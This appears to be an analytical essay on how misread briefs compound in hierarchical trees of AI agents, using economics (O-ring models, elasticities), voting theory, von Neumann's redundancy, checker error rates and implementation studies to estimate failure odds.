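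To see how the two rules differ, suppose ε is 1% and one misreading in 100 leads to an action that the company has forbidden. The chance of at least one such action across M handoffs is 1 − 0.9999^M, which is 0.8% in the tree with 84 handoffs and 10.5% in the tree with a fan-out of 10 and 1,110 handoffs. Both trees have a depth of 3, so misreadings reduce the survey's value by about 3% on average in each. Judging the trees only by the usefulness of their results would therefore miss the larger tree's higher risk of a forbidden action.

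Harm need not follow a strict maximum, since two offices losing their records is worse than one. But harm is not divided by N. Each leaf's useful work is a share of the product, so one leaf's failure to do its work matters less in a larger tree. A lost record is just as bad in a tree with 1,000 leaves as in one with 64, and the larger tree has more leaves that could cause such a loss.

Attackers exploit this asymmetry. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a conflict in which the defending group is as strong as its weakest member and the attacking group is as strong as its best member. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI, because progress on some tasks leaves the others as bottlenecks. But they may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Jones's examples are hackers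 who use AI to attack the financial system or a virology lab.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Does the O-Ring model hold for AIs?* argues that many safety problems have a weakest-link structure and suggests that two different AI models working together might combine the worst of both. That seems right if every part of the product passes through both models, but too pessimistic for a tree that gives half its briefs to each. If one model causes harm more often than the other, such a tree's risk falls between the risks of using either model alone.

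### What economists assume about production

Economists who model whole economies disagree about which of these rules is right. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Garett Jones assigns each rule to a different part of the economy. In the O-ring sector, one weak link can destroy a product's value. A slightly flawed microchip is worthless, and a slightly flawed designer garment sells at a steep discount. In the foolproof sector, quantity can replace quality, so two mediocre gardeners can do the work of one excellent one. High-level legal cases belong to the O-ring sector and routine ones to the foolproof sector.

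The model is meant to explain why differences in skill have a modest effect on wages within a country but are associated with huge differences in productivity between countries. Two workers with a quality of 0.9 produce 90% as much as two perfect workers in the foolproof sector, but only 81% as much in an O-ring process with two steps. Less skilled workers therefore choose foolproof jobs, where they earn only slightly less than skilled workers. A country without highly skilled workers can't avoid the loss this way, because its whole O-ring sector produces less.

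A company with a good AI model and a cheaper one could sort its work in the same way. Suppose the good model misreads 1% of briefs and the cheaper one misreads 2%. Using the cheaper model for the payroll program would cut the chance of a clean run from 43% to 18%. Using it for the survey would raise the average loss from 3% to 6%, which the savings might justify.

Garett Jones admits that the contrast is starker than reality. He cites an estimate by Hendricks that the elasticity of substitution between workers of different skill may be about five rather than infinite, which corresponds to an r of 0.8. If one of 64 parts had quality 0.1 and the rest were perfect, the generalised mean with this r would be 0.984, almost the same as the average.

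*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts the whole economy on the weak-link side. Its baseline elasticity between tasks is 0.3, which corresponds to an r of about −2.3 and would give the same product a value of 0.53. Jones and Tonetti base this partly on studies of how easily machines replace labour. A review of those studies argues for an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers estimate it at between about 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such numbers as upper limits, because firms can also switch tasks from people to machines, which makes labour look easier to replace than any one task is.

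Their other evidence is that the share of US business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. Its fall suggests that computing became so cheap because other inputs were limiting production.

In their simulations, growth speeds up slowly because people still do some essential tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

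In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's multiplication to a single worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others. Suppose someone does ten tasks at a quality of 0.95, and a machine takes over five of them at the same quality. If the extra time raises the quality of the other five to 0.97, the product is 66% of its maximum instead of 60%. The remaining human tasks have become more valuable, so the worker's income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many workers it will displace. Those measures add up the exposure of separate tasks, which applies an averaging rule to work that follows a weakest-link rule.

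### Can firms reorganise around a bottleneck?

An obvious weakness of these models is that firms can work to relieve bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks through a single stock of knowledge. In reality, companies would direct their research at the bottleneck tasks, because improving those would pay best. Coey also doubts that relationships estimated from the past 40 years will still hold with AI, though he concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a better model.

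Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the assumption that there is a fixed set of necessary tasks that people will be slow to hand over. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering for the argument once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that general-purpose robots will make this happen by around 2030. Energy and other bottlenecks would remain, but they would not limit growth to the slow pace at which human workers improve. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon machines can do every necessary task, and much less about the aggregation rule.

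Demirer and colleagues model the reorganisation. In their example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the person has to check only the draft. Adding a step to such a chain requires no extra check, so a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better. In data on occupations, the steps done by AI tended to come in unbroken runs, as their model predicts. But a language model supplied the order of the steps, so this is only moderate support.

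The saving depends on whether the person can spot a fault in the draft. The model assumes that checking the report takes the same effort however many steps came before it. This assumption is doubtful for interpretive errors, because a report that mistakenly covers last year's customers can look just as good as one that covers this year's.

Measuring the elasticity is also hard, even for a narrow kind of work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' labour and computing power can replace each other. The two were substitutes in one version of their model, with an elasticity above 1, but complements in another, with an elasticity below 1, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. The data therefore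 can't establish whether r is above or below 0 for AI research, which determines whether a missing input reduces output to zero.

Even a precise estimate would be little help in understanding misread briefs, because the economists' elasticities mostly describe what happens when an input is scarce, whereas a misreading produces the wrong thing in the normal amount. Scarcity is also easier to notice. A firm that can't get enough electricians sees projects running late and can train more of them or redesign its buildings. A company whose agent misread "holiday pay" may see a finished program and no reason to change anything. It has to learn which kinds of brief its agents tend to misread before it can reorganise, for instance by giving those jobs to a person or writing the briefs differently.

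## How far do repetition, voting and checking change the odds?

The simplest models assumed that nobody catches a misreading. One way to relax this assumption is redundancy, which means giving the same subtask to several agents and combining their answers. Suppose three agents read the brief at every handoff in the payroll tree, and each writes down its interpretation. The interpretation that at least two share goes forward.

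### Three readings of every brief

As a worst case, assume that any two wrong readings agree with each other. The vote then goes wrong whenever two or three of the readers are wrong. There are three ways to pick two wrong readers, each with probability ε²(1 − ε), and all three are wrong with probability ε³. The error rate after the vote is therefore

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

At an ε of 1% this is 0.0298%, or about one in 3,400. The chance that 84 handoffs produce no misreadings rises from 43% (0.99^84) to 97.5% (0.999702^84). In the tree with 1,110 handoffs, it rises from 0.0014%, or one run in 70,000, to 72%.

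Tripling the reading takes 252 readings instead of 84. The total stays this low only because the company doesn't triple the work as well. If each reader also carried out the subtask, with its own copy of everything below it, the copies would multiply at each level, and the company would need 1,728 leaves instead of 64.

The gain depends on the readers making independent mistakes. Suppose that with probability 0.1 all three share one draw, so that whatever one of them makes of the brief, the others do too. In those cases the vote is no better than a single reader. The error rate becomes

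0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.0298% = 0.127%

and the clean rate falls to 0.99873^84, or about 90%. Shared draws now cause about four fifths of the remaining errors, and extra readers can't remove them. Even with an unlimited number of readers, the error rate would be 0.1% and the clean rate 92%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) assumes that a group's members err independently and that each is right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse. A majority of 101 voters is right 98% of the time if p is 0.6, and 2% of the time if p is 0.4. When p is above one half, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, which is why *Reliable computation from contextual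 correlations* (2017) treats any computation that beats chance as one that repetition can make reliable.

The theorem also gives a reason to vote at each handoff rather than only at the end. Suppose the company orders three complete payroll programs from three separate trees, and each has a 43% chance of being clean. Because that is below one half, the chance that at least two are clean is even lower, at 40%, and the company would do slightly better by picking one program at random.

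Voting improves accuracy only on briefs for which p is above one half, so a high average p is not enough. Suppose one brief in 100 is so ambiguous that agents misread it 80% of the time, while they misread the others 0.2% of the time. The average error rate is again 1%. But a majority of three agents will misread an ambiguous brief 90% of the time, so voting cuts the average error rate only to 0.9%. The payroll tree's clean rate rises only from 43% to 47%.

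Most tests of AI agents would miss this difference. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that always fails on certain tasks can have the same accuracy score as one that fails at random. They propose running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of runs that succeed. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They count a high score as a strength, since users can learn what to expect, but of two agents with the same accuracy, the more consistent one gains less from voting over repeated runs.

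### Copies and separate parts

Engineers met the same problem in early computers, whose vacuum tubes often failed. In a set of lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether a machine made of unreliable parts could still be reliable. One of his basic parts received three signals and passed on whatever the majority carried. This part could itself fail, with probability w. If each incoming signal is independently wrong with probability η, and all three ought to be the same, the output is wrong with probability

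w + (1 − 2w)(3η² − 2η³)

After many such votes in a row, the error rate settles near w + 3w² when w is small. With a w of 8%, it settles at just over 10%. If w is one sixth or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%, however accurate the original signals were.

The formula holds only if the three signals are copies of one message. If a part combines three different messages, any wrong one may spoil the output, and the error rate can be as high as w + 3η. Likewise, if each agent is wrong 1% of the time and the voting never fails, a vote among three copies of a subtask is wrong 0.03% of the time, but three separate subtasks that must all be right fail about 3% of the time. The 64 leaves of the payroll tree are separate subtasks, so having many of them doesn't protect against errors.

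A useful machine has to combine different messages, which makes errors more frequent, and vote on copies to reduce them. Von Neumann proved that alternating the two steps keeps errors under control if each part fails less than 0.73% of the time. For a final error rate of 2%, each part must fail no more than 0.41% of the time.

His first design triples the machinery at every step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 parts, which he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe. A second design carries each signal on a bundle of wires and restores the majority within the bundle after each step. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes, built from parts that fail 0.5% of the time, would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. Adding a quarter more wires would make the machine 1,600 times as reliable. The design also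 shuffles the wires between votes, because wires that branch from the same source carry the same error and should not be counted together in the next vote.

Later constructions keep this alternation between computing and correcting errors, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023). *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives an exact limit for tree-shaped circuits whose parts have two inputs. These circuits can compute anything reliably if each part fails less than (3 − √7)/4 of the time, or about 8.9%.

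Noise also increases the number of levels a circuit needs. In *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, Sun (2025) explains a proof by Evans and Schulman that covers parts with k inputs. If each part flips its result with probability w, the output of a circuit with many inputs can be reliable only if k(1 − 2w)² exceeds 1. This is the same condition as the Kesten-Stigum threshold for recovering the root's decision from the leaves. Above the threshold, a large circuit with three inputs per part needs at least about 4% more levels than one made of perfect parts if its parts fail 1% of the time, and about 68% more if they fail 10% of the time.

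### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that applies voting to language models. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent in MAKER makes one move and passes the resulting position to the next agent. The task follows a strict weakest-link rule, so a single model that got 99.9% of moves right would practically never finish.

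For each move, MAKER collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the right answer has probability p and there is one rival with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. So the chance that the right answer wins is

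1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a p of 99.9%, a lead of two votes would complete the million moves 35% of the time, and a lead of three would complete them 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and the system made every move correctly.

The same rule would suit the payroll tree. With ε at 1%, taking readings at each handoff until one answer leads by two makes 99.1% of runs clean. This takes 2.04 readings per handoff on average, so it is more reliable than always collecting three and uses fewer readings.

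MAKER still needed more than three million model calls. Its total cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps, because longer tasks need a larger lead in the vote. But the method depends on giving each agent only a small step. Two long answers rarely match unless both are right throughout, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves each agent makes.

Voting on each step also requires someone to know what the steps are. MAKER's agents received a correct strategy, the exact position of the disks and the previous move in their prompts, so none had to work out what a parent wanted or how to divide the puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that voting can nearly eliminate execution errors, but it gives much less evidence about errors of interpretation. Every move also had a single right answer, so a program could compare answers character by character. Two correct readings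 of a payroll brief could use different words, and another model would have to judge, perhaps wrongly, whether they agree.

The errors were also not fully independent. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs never failed on the same move. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, particularly when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. MAKER discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which removed many of these shared failures.

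One move took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the sample wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. This looks like a small interpretive error that several agents shared. The wrong answers recorded the resulting position in two different ways, which helped by splitting their votes.

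In a preliminary experiment closer to real delegation, agents repeatedly split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on both the splits and the answers. As the number of votes required rose, the system reached 100% accuracy on five-digit multiplication and 95% on six-digit multiplication. Arithmetic is still an easy test of splitting, because a bad split of a multiplication problem is much easier to recognise than a bad split of a payroll program.

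### Combining answers level by level

When all the leaves answer the same question, a tree can combine their answers a little at each level. The averaging model of Liu and colleagues, introduced earlier for independent errors, also covers correlated ones. Let V be the error variance of each child's estimate, ρ the correlation between siblings' errors, and σ_c² the distortion that each message adds. When a parent averages b children, the shared part of their errors survives and the rest shrinks by a factor of b:

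V at the next level = (ρ + (1 − ρ)/b) × V + σ_c²/b

Repeating this moves V towards the value at which it stops changing, which is

σ_c²/((b − 1)(1 − ρ))

Extra depth cannot reduce the error below this floor. With a fan-out of 4, the floor is 0.33σ_c² if siblings err independently and 0.48σ_c² if ρ is 0.3. If the leaves are already more accurate than the floor, each added level makes the result worse.

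The recursion underestimates how much error from a shared model remains after averaging. It implies that the leaves' own errors vanish in a deep enough tree, even if siblings share many of them, because it applies ρ afresh to each group of siblings and so makes errors in distant branches only weakly correlated. In a 64-leaf tree with a ρ of 0.3, two leaves in different main branches have a correlation of only 0.07, and 11% of the variance of a single leaf remains after averaging. If all 64 leaves ran on one model and every pair had a correlation of 0.3, 31% would remain.

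Yes-or-no questions behave differently, because a majority vote can strengthen a weak signal. Define the signal as twice the probability of being right, minus 1, so that a coin toss has a signal of 0 and certainty has a signal of 1. If messages flip with some probability, the signal shrinks by a factor γ, which is 1 minus twice that probability. A majority vote among independent children multiplies a weak signal by g, which is 1.5 for three children and 1.875 for five. If all the children share one vote, the majority adds nothing. With shared votes occurring with probability ρ, each level multiplies a weak signal by

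α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)g)

Liu and colleagues prove that if α is greater than 1, even a slight lean towards the right answer grows from level to level until it reaches a ceiling. Otherwise the result approaches a coin toss as the tree gets deeper. With three independent children, α exceeds 1 only if fewer than one message in six is flipped, the same limit that von Neumann found for his voting components. A correlation of ρ = 0.3 between the children lowers that limit from about 17% to about 13%.

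They also prove that the signal can't grow faster than the square root of the number of leaves. If spending more on one agent improves its own signal at least that quickly, the money is better spent on that agent.

They tested the threshold in simulations. In one setting, each parent had five children, γ was 0.6 and the leaves were right 52.5% of the time. The formula puts the threshold at a ρ of about 0.24, and the simulated trees changed from amplifying the signal to losing it around that point. The simulated votes came from the same model as the proof, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show that real AI teams behave this way.

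### When every copy has the same wrong brief

Voting can't correct an instruction that was already wrong when the agents received it. If the root agent mistakenly asks for public-holiday rates in its brief, three agents that read the brief correctly will agree on the wrong program, and their agreement will look like evidence that the program is right.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, make this point about a system that looks up official hazard codes for chemicals. One agent finds the web page for a substance, a second turns it into images, and a third reads the codes. Suppose three copies of the third agent read the codes and vote. If the first agent opens the page for the wrong substance, all three copies will read the wrong page, and their vote can't reveal the mistake.

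Voting helps the payroll tree much less if some briefs are themselves wrong. The 1% error rate ε includes both bad briefs and misread ones. Suppose each accounts for half. Three independent readers nearly eliminate the misreadings but don't reduce the 0.5% of bad briefs, so the clean rate is 65% instead of 97.5%. To catch the bad briefs, the redundancy has to start higher up the tree. For example, three agents could each write the brief from the company's original request, or each reader could see that request alongside the brief.

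Tunctürk and colleagues tested whether voting among three different models helps with the last step. Every model received a saved image of the correct page, so the experiment didn't test errors from the earlier agents. On substances with several hazard codes, GPT-5-mini failed in none of its 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model in 30 of 70. The majority was wrong once in 70 runs. Voting protected the system from its weakest model, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have done at least as well.

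This is expected when voters differ so much in quality. If the two weaker models failed independently and always agreed when wrong, they would outvote the best one about 4% of the time. The sample contained only nine substances, each submitted ten times, so the exact failure rates are unreliable.

The vote counter can also fail, and the system can't be more reliable than its counter. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a counter failing 5% of the time would largely erase the vote's advantage over the middle model. In a delegation tree, the counter is often another language model, which reads three reports and decides which agree.

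### What a checker adds

A checker reviews one answer instead of collecting several. Suppose that after each handoff the child states its reading of the brief, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The checker accepts a wrong reading with probability m (the miss rate) and rejects a right one with probability f (the false-alarm rate). After each rejection, a fresh agent reads the brief, until the checker accepts a reading.

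In each round, the checker accepts a wrong reading with probability εm and a right one with probability (1 − ε)(1 − f). The error rate among accepted readings is therefore

εm/(εm + (1 − ε)(1 − f))

When ε is small, this is close to ε × m/(1 − f). With an ε of 1%, a miss rate (m) of 20% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 10%, the error rate falls to 0.22% and the payroll tree's clean rate rises to 83%. Each handoff takes about 1.12 readings on average and the same number of checks. To match three independent votes, the checker would have to miss fewer than 3% of misreadings.

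False alarms waste time and also lower the clean rate, because each one discards a right reading, and the replacement may be wrong and still pass the check. If the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 50%, the clean rate would fall from 83% to 71%. A checker that accepts right and wrong readings equally often has no effect on the error rate.

The final error rate also depends on how alarms are handled. If the original agent revises its reading after an alarm, it may abandon a correct one to satisfy the checker. Doing so after just 5% of false alarms would alone put new errors into about 0.5% of handoffs, more than twice as many as the checker misses. If alarms go to a person instead, the first round of checks in the payroll tree produces about eight false alarms per run and less than one real one. With 12 in 13 alarms false, that person will probably start dismissing them without checking.

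A single check on the finished program is much less effective in large trees. With the same miss and false-alarm rates, and a complete rerun after each rejection, 77% of accepted payroll programs would be clean, close to the 83% from checking every handoff. But in the tree with 1,110 handoffs, checking each one gives a clean program 8% of the time, while a final check would accept about 15,000 faulty programs for every clean one.

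All of these figures assume that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's. Two agents that run on the same model may well find the same wrong reading natural. Suppose a good checker misses only 5% of ordinary misreadings, with false alarms at 10%, but 30% of misreadings fall into a blind spot that it shares with the worker. Its overall miss rate is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 33.5%

and the payroll tree's clean rate is 73%, compared with 95% if there were no blind spot. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot would leave the clean rate at 73%. It would catch a few more ordinary misreadings, but its extra false alarms would cancel the gain.

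A checker from a different developer may share fewer blind spots with the worker, though the nine grading models described earlier were worth only about two independent judges. Debate between agents does not guarantee a reliable check either. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses checks that can be trusted when they certify a claim, and it leaves debate out of its model because the agents' messages are persuasive and sometimes confidently wrong.

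The information a checker has probably matters more than the model it runs on. As noted earlier, code built on the wrong meaning of "holiday pay" can match both its brief and the rest of the program. A real payslip from an employee who took leave last month would expose the mistake, because it shows what the company means by "holiday pay".

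## Did multiplying small failure chances predict how human organisations perform?

Political scientists were multiplying small chances of failure long before anyone built teams of AI agents. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973) describes how the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, tried to create jobs for unemployed people in Oakland, California, by funding public works. Pressman and Wildavsky blame the programme's troubles more on the number of people who had to agree than on opponents.

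### Seventy chances to say no

In the book, a decision point is a moment when people must agree to something for the programme to continue, and a clearance is one participant's agreement. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, requiring 70 clearances in total. If each clearance independently has a 99% chance, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.99^70, or 49%. A delegation tree with 70 handoffs, each with an independent 1% chance of error, has the same chance of finishing without an error.

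The book also considers participants who are less likely to agree. With a 95% chance of agreement at each clearance, the programme passes them all 2.8% of the time. With 90% it does so about once in 1,600 attempts, and with 80% about once in six million. At 80%, the programme is more likely than not to have failed by the fourth clearance.

*Can Implementation Work?* quotes Pressman and Wildavsky's conclusion that people should normally expect new programmes to fail to get off the ground, and even the luckier ones to take a long time. Even with a 99% chance of agreement at each step, half of all programmes of this size would be stopped, yet governments do carry out many programmes.

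### Four ways to improve the odds

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, describes how Elinor Bowen answered the puzzle in 1982 by relaxing the assumption that clearances are independent. Bowen also brought in the rule for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The result was much more optimistic, and it gave officials four tactics: try again, settle clearances in packages, build a bandwagon, or shrink the programme. Some invented numbers show how much each could matter:

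| What changes | All agree, at 90% per clearance | All agree, at 99% per clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06% | 49% |
| Every refusal gets one second attempt | 49% | 99% |
| Ten packages replace 70 clearances | 35% | 90% |
| Each agreement cuts the next chance of refusal by a tenth | 36% | 90% |
| The programme needs only 35 clearances | 2.5% | 70% |

Persistence works because a clearance that can be attempted twice fails only if both attempts fail. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, both fail 1% of the time, so the clearance succeeds 99% of the time. A third attempt raises that to 99.9%, and the programme then gets through all its clearances 93% of the time.

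This assumes that someone who has refused is as likely as anyone else to agree when asked again. Someone who refused because a form was missing may well agree a week later, but someone who thinks the programme is illegal probably won't. If one refusal in ten is final, even unlimited retries raise the chance of each clearance only from 90% to 99%, and the programme still fails half the time.

In a package, participants settle several questions together. The table assumes that one deal replacing seven clearances is as likely to be agreed as a single clearance was. That is optimistic, because a bigger deal gives people more to object to. But seven separate clearances, each with an independent 90% chance, would all pass only 48% of the time. The package helps if its chance of agreement is higher than 48%, which may often be the case because a participant who dislikes one item can accept it in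 return for another.

In a bandwagon, each agreement makes later participants more likely to agree. In the table's 90% column, the first participant has a 10% chance of refusing, the second 9%, the third 8.1%, and so on. By the thirtieth clearance the chance is below half a percent, so nearly all the risk comes from the early clearances. Refusals could spread in the same way, but when every clearance is necessary, the first refusal stops the programme and later ones do no further damage.

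Halving the programme replaces its chance of success with the square root of that chance, which helps a lot when the chance is moderate but little when it is very low. A smaller programme also delivers less. Suppose its value is proportional to the number of clearances it needs. At 99% per clearance, cutting the number from 70 to 35 would lower the expected value, because half the value at a 70% chance is worth less than the full value at 49%. At 90% per clearance, the expected value would be highest with only nine or ten clearances.

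Officials can also combine these tactics. With ten packages, two attempts at each and a 90% chance of agreement per attempt, the programme has a 90% chance of success. The same 90% chance of agreement at each request can therefore lead to success once in 1,600 attempts or nine times in ten, depending on how officials organise the requests.

### Was there any evidence for the 99%?

Alexander tested how sensitive the original model is and concluded that its "proof" depends on its assumptions and computations. He also concluded that its probability estimates have no empirical basis and that it fits only one special case of implementation.

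The lack of evidence for the probabilities is the most damaging of these. Oakland was a single troubled programme, which is compatible with almost any chance of agreement below 100%. The success of other programmes doesn't refute the multiplication either. If 90% of programmes with 70 clearances get through, and the clearances are independent, each clearance must have about a one in 665 chance of a final refusal. That may be the true rate, but nobody could tell without counting how many requests officials made, how many were refused, and how many of the refusals lasted.

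The formula also applies a weakest-link rule to the whole programme. Government programmes often have parts that can succeed alone, and Pressman and Wildavsky give a chapter to two smaller ones in Oakland, business loans and a health centre. Suppose 70 clearances belong to seven separate projects, with ten each. If each clearance has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all seven projects go ahead is 49%, but on average 90% of them do. An observer who expected all seven would call about half of such programmes failures, though someone who counted finished projects would be fairly satisfied.

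Alexander adds that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on one another. Participants who will need each other's help later have a reason to settle their differences now, whereas in the simple model each additional participant is just another chance of refusal. For example, a city department that wants federal money next year is less likely to hold up a federal project this year. Removing this dependence would leave fewer links but might make the remaining ones less reliable.

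A programme can also pass all 70 clearances and still end up quite different from what its designers intended, because each participant may agree only after changing something. Peter Hupe, who revisited Pressman and Wildavsky's book in 2011, called the claim that longer chains produce less faithful results the "thesis of incongruent implementation". That claim is closer to the problem of misread briefs than the original question about approval was.

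An extra link can make the result more or less accurate, depending on what the people there do. Suppose 10% of instructions are already wrong when they reach a new office, and the office garbles 1% of the correct ones. It adds errors to 0.9% of all instructions. If it also corrects more than 9% of the wrong ones, the longer chain is more accurate. An office might manage this if it knows local conditions, but not if it only forwards messages. The number of links is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy unless the links are similar.

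### The two watchmakers

The models so far predict whether the work gets finished, but how much work each failure destroys also matters. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. When he answers the phone, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

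Suppose that each time either man adds a part, there is a 1% chance that the phone interrupts him. Tempus finishes a watch without interruption in about one attempt in 23,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but about nine in ten attempts at an assembly succeed. Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch.

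The true figure is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's article, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing that the calculation was wrong, and gives a corrected one based on work by Tom Leighton. Let p be the chance of an interruption at each step, and let S_k be the average number of steps needed to get k parts together. To add the last part, the watchmaker first has to assemble the other k − 1, and he has to do all of this 1/(1 − p) times on average before a call fails to interrupt the last step. So

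S_k = (1 + S_(k−1))/(1 − p)

Starting from S_0 = 0, this gives

S_k = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1)/p

With p at 1%, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each assembly and 1,174 for the whole watch, so he is 1,973 times as fast. Simon's version in effect counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts. Five is the average number lost when the phone rings, but most of his attempts succeed and take all ten steps.

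Simon used the parable to argue that complex forms evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, and he warned readers not to take the numbers seriously. For organisations, the parable suggests keeping what is already settled. If a new mayor's refusal means obtaining every earlier clearance again, the programme resembles one of Tempus's watches. If the finished projects and signed agreements stand, the refusal sets the programme back much less.

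Hora's watch has the same shape as the delegation tree with a fan-out of 10 and a depth of 3. It has 1,000 elementary parts, and Hora makes 1,110 joins, one for each handoff in the tree. But his advantage depends on the interruption being obvious. If instead 1% of joins are faulty, one faulty join ruins the watch, and nothing falls apart, Tempus produces a working watch once in 23,000 attempts with his 1,000 joins, and Hora only once in 70,000 with his 1,110. Subassemblies therefore slightly reduce the chance of a working watch unless someone tests them.

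If Hora could test every finished subassembly perfectly, he would again need only about 1,230 steps per working watch. Tempus would need about 23 million if he could test only complete watches. So dividing the work helps again, even more than in the parable, if someone can test each piece alone against something other than the brief it was built from.

Saltzer distinguishes two uses of hierarchy, stability and delegation, and illustrates delegation with internet names. Whoever runs "edu" lets a university choose its own name, the university lets a laboratory choose one below that, and the laboratory names its computers. Each only has to avoid using a name twice within its own domain. This kind of delegation is unusually safe because everyone can check their own part without knowing what anyone above them intended. Saltzer also warns that the correct hierarchy can be very hard to find among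 thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. A root that divides payroll work wrongly gives its children stable pieces that don't belong together.

### Approval by all or by any

Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation counts every blocked programme as a loss, but some programmes deserve to be blocked. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, include both kinds of mistake. They compare a "hierarchy", in which a project needs the approval of two bureaus, with a "polyarchy", in which two firms judge projects separately and either can go ahead alone. If one judge approves a given project with probability p, and the two judge independently, then

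P(approved by both) = p²

P(approved by at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

The gap is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless the judges are certain to accept or certain to reject, so in all other cases a polyarchy accepts more projects, both good and bad. If each judge accepts 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, the hierarchy accepts 81% of the good and 4% of the bad, while the polyarchy accepts 99% of the good and 36% of the bad.

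Which form is better depends on the share of good projects and on how much good projects gain and bad ones lose. If those amounts are equal, the polyarchy earns more at these acceptance rates when over 64% of projects are good. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the polyarchy does better by comparison as the projects on offer improve.

By the same reasoning, a chain of 70 clearances can filter out bad programmes even when each participant is a poor judge. Suppose each participant agrees to a sound programme 99% of the time and to an unsound one 90% of the time. After 70 clearances, only 0.06% of unsound programmes survive, but the chain also rejects a huge share of sound ones, 51%. Sah and Stiglitz also point out that the arrangement affects how people judge. A bureau that receives only projects another bureau has approved has different information from a firm working alone, and sensible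 judges would adjust their standards to reflect that.

Their comparison changes when a rejected item can be retried. Suppose each child in the payroll tree misreads its brief 1% of the time, and two independent checkers review each reading with the same acceptance rates, 90% for right readings and 20% for wrong ones. After every rejection, a fresh agent reads the brief. The clean rate is 96% if both checkers must approve and 73% if either can, compared with 83% for a single checker. In the two-bureau model, a good project is lost for ever once rejected, but here rejecting right readings adds only about a quarter of a reading per handoff on average. Requiring both approvals is therefore much more attractive for briefs than for investments, at least while rejected briefs can be read again.

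### Refused clearances and misread briefs

The biggest difference between Oakland and a delegation tree is that people know when they have been refused. An official who is refused a permit can ask again, offer a compromise or appeal to someone senior. An agent that misreads "holiday pay" usually reports that the job is done, so the mistake doesn't prompt another attempt.

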